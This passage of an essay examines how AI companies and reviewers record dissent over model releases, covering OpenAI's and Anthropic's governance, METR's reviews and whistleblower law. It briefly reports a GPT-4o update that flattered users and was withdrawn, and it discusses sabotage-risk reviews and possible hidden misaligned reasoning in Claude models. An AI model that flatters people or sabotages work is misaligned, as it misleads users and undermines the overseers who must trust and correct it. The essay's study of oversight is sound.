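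Fouchier's paper received 12 yes votes and six noes, a majority of exactly two-thirds. The six noes would have blocked it in the internet standards group's last-resort vote, which allows at most two, and a single no would have been enough under an individual veto.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health, which soon became public, that officials' choice of agenda and speakers favoured publication and gave the board a one-sided picture of the risks and benefits. The agency disputed this. A score for the paper's danger could not have recorded his complaint, which was about the evidence the board received. If Osterholm was right, the twelve votes in favour were also less informative than they looked, because the same selection of evidence could have misled all twelve members.

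## Who can object to a model release, and what is recorded

The biosecurity board that considered the bird flu papers could only advise the government. Similarly, when an AI company wants to release a model, its safety reviewers usually only assess the danger, and more senior people decide whether to release it.

The table shows the arrangements at four companies. The entries for Google DeepMind and Microsoft describe frameworks those companies published in February 2025.

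| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Written case for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | A justification for accepting the remaining risk |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A Risk Report, with colleagues' feedback on it |
| Google DeepMind | Teams that write a safety case | A governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council | The safety case, which argues that the safeguards are adequate |
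| Microsoft | Teams that test the model and its safeguards | Executive officers or their delegates | A recommendation arguing that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk |

When a Google DeepMind model reaches a "critical capability level", such as being able to give serious help with a cyberattack, it can go on general release only after the governance body finds the safety case adequate. The body as a whole can therefore stop a release. At Microsoft, executive officers can reject a recommendation, and employees can raise concerns anonymously.

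Each written case is an argument for going ahead. It may address reviewers' objections, but a reader can't tell from the answer how many reviewers objected or how strongly.

### OpenAI's advisers and the committee above them

The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from different departments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's 2025 update to the framework, the group can advise approving a release, running more tests or adding stronger protections. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, so a warning from the group is advisory. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation and the test results behind it.

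In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European law. Under the framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. When it does accept a risk, it records why, and which foreseeable changes could make that reasoning fail. Objectors can check this reasoning later. But the framework contains no voting rule and no requirement to record which advisers disagreed, so a unanimous recommendation and a narrow one could lead to the same written justification.

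A board committee has more power than the advisers. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, after negotiating terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to Delaware News (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee can therefore act on a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. A director reviewing internet standards, by contrast, needs a reason from a published list to object.

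The terms also separate the committee from the business. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board, and the corporation's directors must set aside shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions. Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that OpenAI also had to add two independent members to the committee and that the attorneys general check on the company every quarter. Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), still considered the new structure contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement on the original plan.

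A committee can halt a release only if it learns of the danger, and both the committee and the advisers depend on the people who test the models for that information. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks. Goryachev (2026) relays that report in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* and says that other groups absorbed the team. The same people may still run the same tests, but they might find it harder to report bad news if they now answer to a manager with a product to launch.

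### The criticism that accompanies Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a more definite process for internal criticism. Experts at the company draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the criticism, then make the decision. They send all of it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors.

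Dissent therefore reaches people who can hold the CEO to account, but normally only after the CEO has decided. The policy doesn't explain how the board or the Trust votes, or what happens if the CEO and the officer disagree. Both have to approve the report, so each presumably has a veto.

Anthropic may argue that its model adds little marginal risk because other companies' models are already dangerous. If it relies heavily on this argument, the board and the Trust must approve the report too, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes. Either can block approval by refusing.

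Model releases are a good place for extra vetoes. Marginal risk, the harm a release adds to the status quo, is the right measure for a single release, but it can justify several releases that are dangerous together. Suppose five companies each have a model that would help attackers, who need only one. Once four have released theirs, the fifth can truthfully claim that its release adds almost no risk. If each company expects the other four to release, all five can make this argument, even though the danger would disappear if they all held back. Each company also has an interest in believing that its rivals will release.

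Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model much more capable than any it has already analysed. It may also start using a new model internally between reports, but must explain in the next report how it decided to do so. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August 2026 report, describes a shorter review before internal use, consisting mostly of discussions among the main people involved. Discussion is quick, but it can leave little written record of who objected, and at that stage nobody has much experience with the model.

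Employees who suspect a breach of Anthropic's policy can report it anonymously, and at least one possible recipient is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one director receives it. The board gets quarterly updates on all these reports, including the unsubstantiated ones. In February 2026, the company added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly.

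This channel is only for reporting rule-breaking. An employee who thinks the company followed every rule but still misjudged the danger has to object through the feedback on the Risk Report. At least 200 employees see the complete report, and other staff with regular clearance see a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, those staff were also supposed to see the complete report. Fewer people can now check the most sensitive evidence, and Anthropic's justification is that it needs tighter security as it grows.

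### Releases that went around or over an objection

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the incident to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

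According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI, the company's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Around the same time, Sam Altman, the CEO, told the directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

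Microsoft never put the India test to a vote, so a better voting rule would not have prevented it. A log of objections would have had no entry for the test, and a reader might have taken that to mean there was no problem. A log of approvals is more useful because a missing entry shows that something went wrong. It would be even better if engineers could not switch on a new model without an approval number from the panel.

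In April 2025, OpenAI overruled a vague objection to an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Some expert testers had said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the formal tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company then admitted publicly that the launch had been the wrong decision.

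The testers had a suspicion that an Apache volunteer could record as −0.5. OpenAI had no measurements to support it and several against it. The public heard about it because the testers turned out to be right, and there may have been similar suspicions about other releases that were wrong. To know how much weight to give such suspicions, a company would have to record all of them and later check how often they were right.

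### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first was a pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it in October 2025 alongside METR's review and one by an internal team. The authors did not accept every criticism, and they published without waiting for everyone to agree. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low but warned that Claude Opus 4 might do some "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss.

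In its two 2026 reviews, METR rates each claim in a company's report on whether the company presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. A "significant issue" casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the report's main conclusion. A "critical issue" is serious enough for METR to reject that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in either review.

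The table counts the ratings in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and in the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Both reviews concern Claude Opus 4.6. The second covers the danger that AI models could take over scientific research and speed it up too much.

| | Sabotage | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
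| Claims rated | 15 | 5 |
| METR agrees | 9 | 4 |
| METR mostly agrees | 5 | 0 |
| METR is uncertain | 1 | 1 |
| Claims with significant issues in the reasoning | 8 | 3 |

METR (2026) thought the evidence in the report on automated research was inadequate, and would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported since Opus 4.6's release that the model was automating an important field of research. The report looks stronger if judged only by the share of claims METR fully agreed with, which was 80%, compared with 60% for the claims about sabotage.

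METR's ratings use the same scale but are not comparable across releases, because METR chooses different claims for each report and can agree with a claim for reasons the company never gave. A reviewer could fix this by rating the same few claims every time, with a probability for each, and by recording separately whether the company's own evidence would have been enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to a common standard. It was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, which makes the companies easier to compare, but it covered internal use rather than the release of particular models.

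A panel deciding on a release also can't use evidence from after the release. For the sabotage review, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. How reassuring this is depends on the danger. If a model could do a research team's job, many people would soon notice, so the absence of such reports is evidence that it can't. But a model with a 5% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe would still have a 99.5% chance of going five weeks without doing so.

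### How a survey lost its dissenters

Anthropic's case on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box, much as an indifferent reviewer and an alarmed one can both leave a blank on a grant form.

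Five of the 16 initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, but did not contact those whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one never answered the question directly. The other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. The method is still biased because nobody questions the reassuring answers, so revisions can only make the results more reassuring. In its updated review, METR assumes Anthropic will correct its description of the missing answer. METR also recommends more neutral wording, a larger sample, and either a "below 1%" option or letting respondents enter any percentage. A panel that runs such a survey should keep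 the first answers alongside the revised ones so readers can see how many people changed their minds.

### What outside reviewers can publish, and when

METR started its official review of the section on automated research on 6 March 2026 and posted the results on 8 May. Opus 4.6 was already in public use, and Anthropic had since developed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. An outside review on this timetable can improve the next report, but it can't stop the release of the model covered by the current one.

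The terms of the pilot also allowed Anthropic to veto the review's publication. Anthropic didn't ask for any redactions, and METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit this power to removing sensitive information. In its current policy, Anthropic already promises that outside reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them.

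The policy requires an outside review only if both a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz recommends that it request one for at least the next report.

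### A rating that divided the company

In that August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

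Anthropic gave a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review, which Anthropic published, described the new rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides.

That is more than most companies reveal about their internal arguments, but it doesn't show how many people took each side or how far apart they were. Mowshowitz, who would have leaned towards "medium", points out that the labels have no strict definition. If one person uses "very low" for any risk under 1% and another only for risks under 0.01%, they can estimate the same risk and still disagree about the label, or agree on the label while their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Recording each person's probability would avoid both problems.

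The model's review also criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have been worthwhile to address some of them in more detail, given more time, but published the report anyway. The objections were advisory and visible to readers, though the model had a conflict of interest, as it noted at the start.

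The August report also disclosed a failure that earlier reviews had missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retroactively raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

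The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and METR had not reviewed the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who rates only the listed claims has nowhere to object to a danger missing from the list. A form should therefore include a question about what the company has failed to consider.

Changing a threshold can also remove the basis for an objection. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" certain attackers, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help without meeting the new threshold. Anthropic says the change tracks the danger more closely, which may well be true, but a reviewer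 who would have objected under the old wording now has no broken rule to cite. A company that changes a threshold should publish whether its current models would have met the old one.

### Legal protection for people who object

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report risks to the authorities or to a manager with power over them. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported and inform directors every quarter.

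The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If project B were a model that could cause an attack on that scale, and reviewer 5 had good evidence of this, the Act would protect reviewer 5's warning. A reviewer who warned of a smaller harm, or who had only a vague suspicion like that of the GPT-4o testers, might have to rely on other employment laws.

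The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further and lists staff freedom to challenge decisions about risk as one sign of a healthy safety culture.

The Californian and European laws protect people who report a danger or a breach, but neither requires a company to record that some of its advisers opposed a release. An adviser who is overruled on a lawful release may have nothing to report under either law. At NASA, by contrast, a formal dissent goes into the project's record even if nobody has broken a rule.
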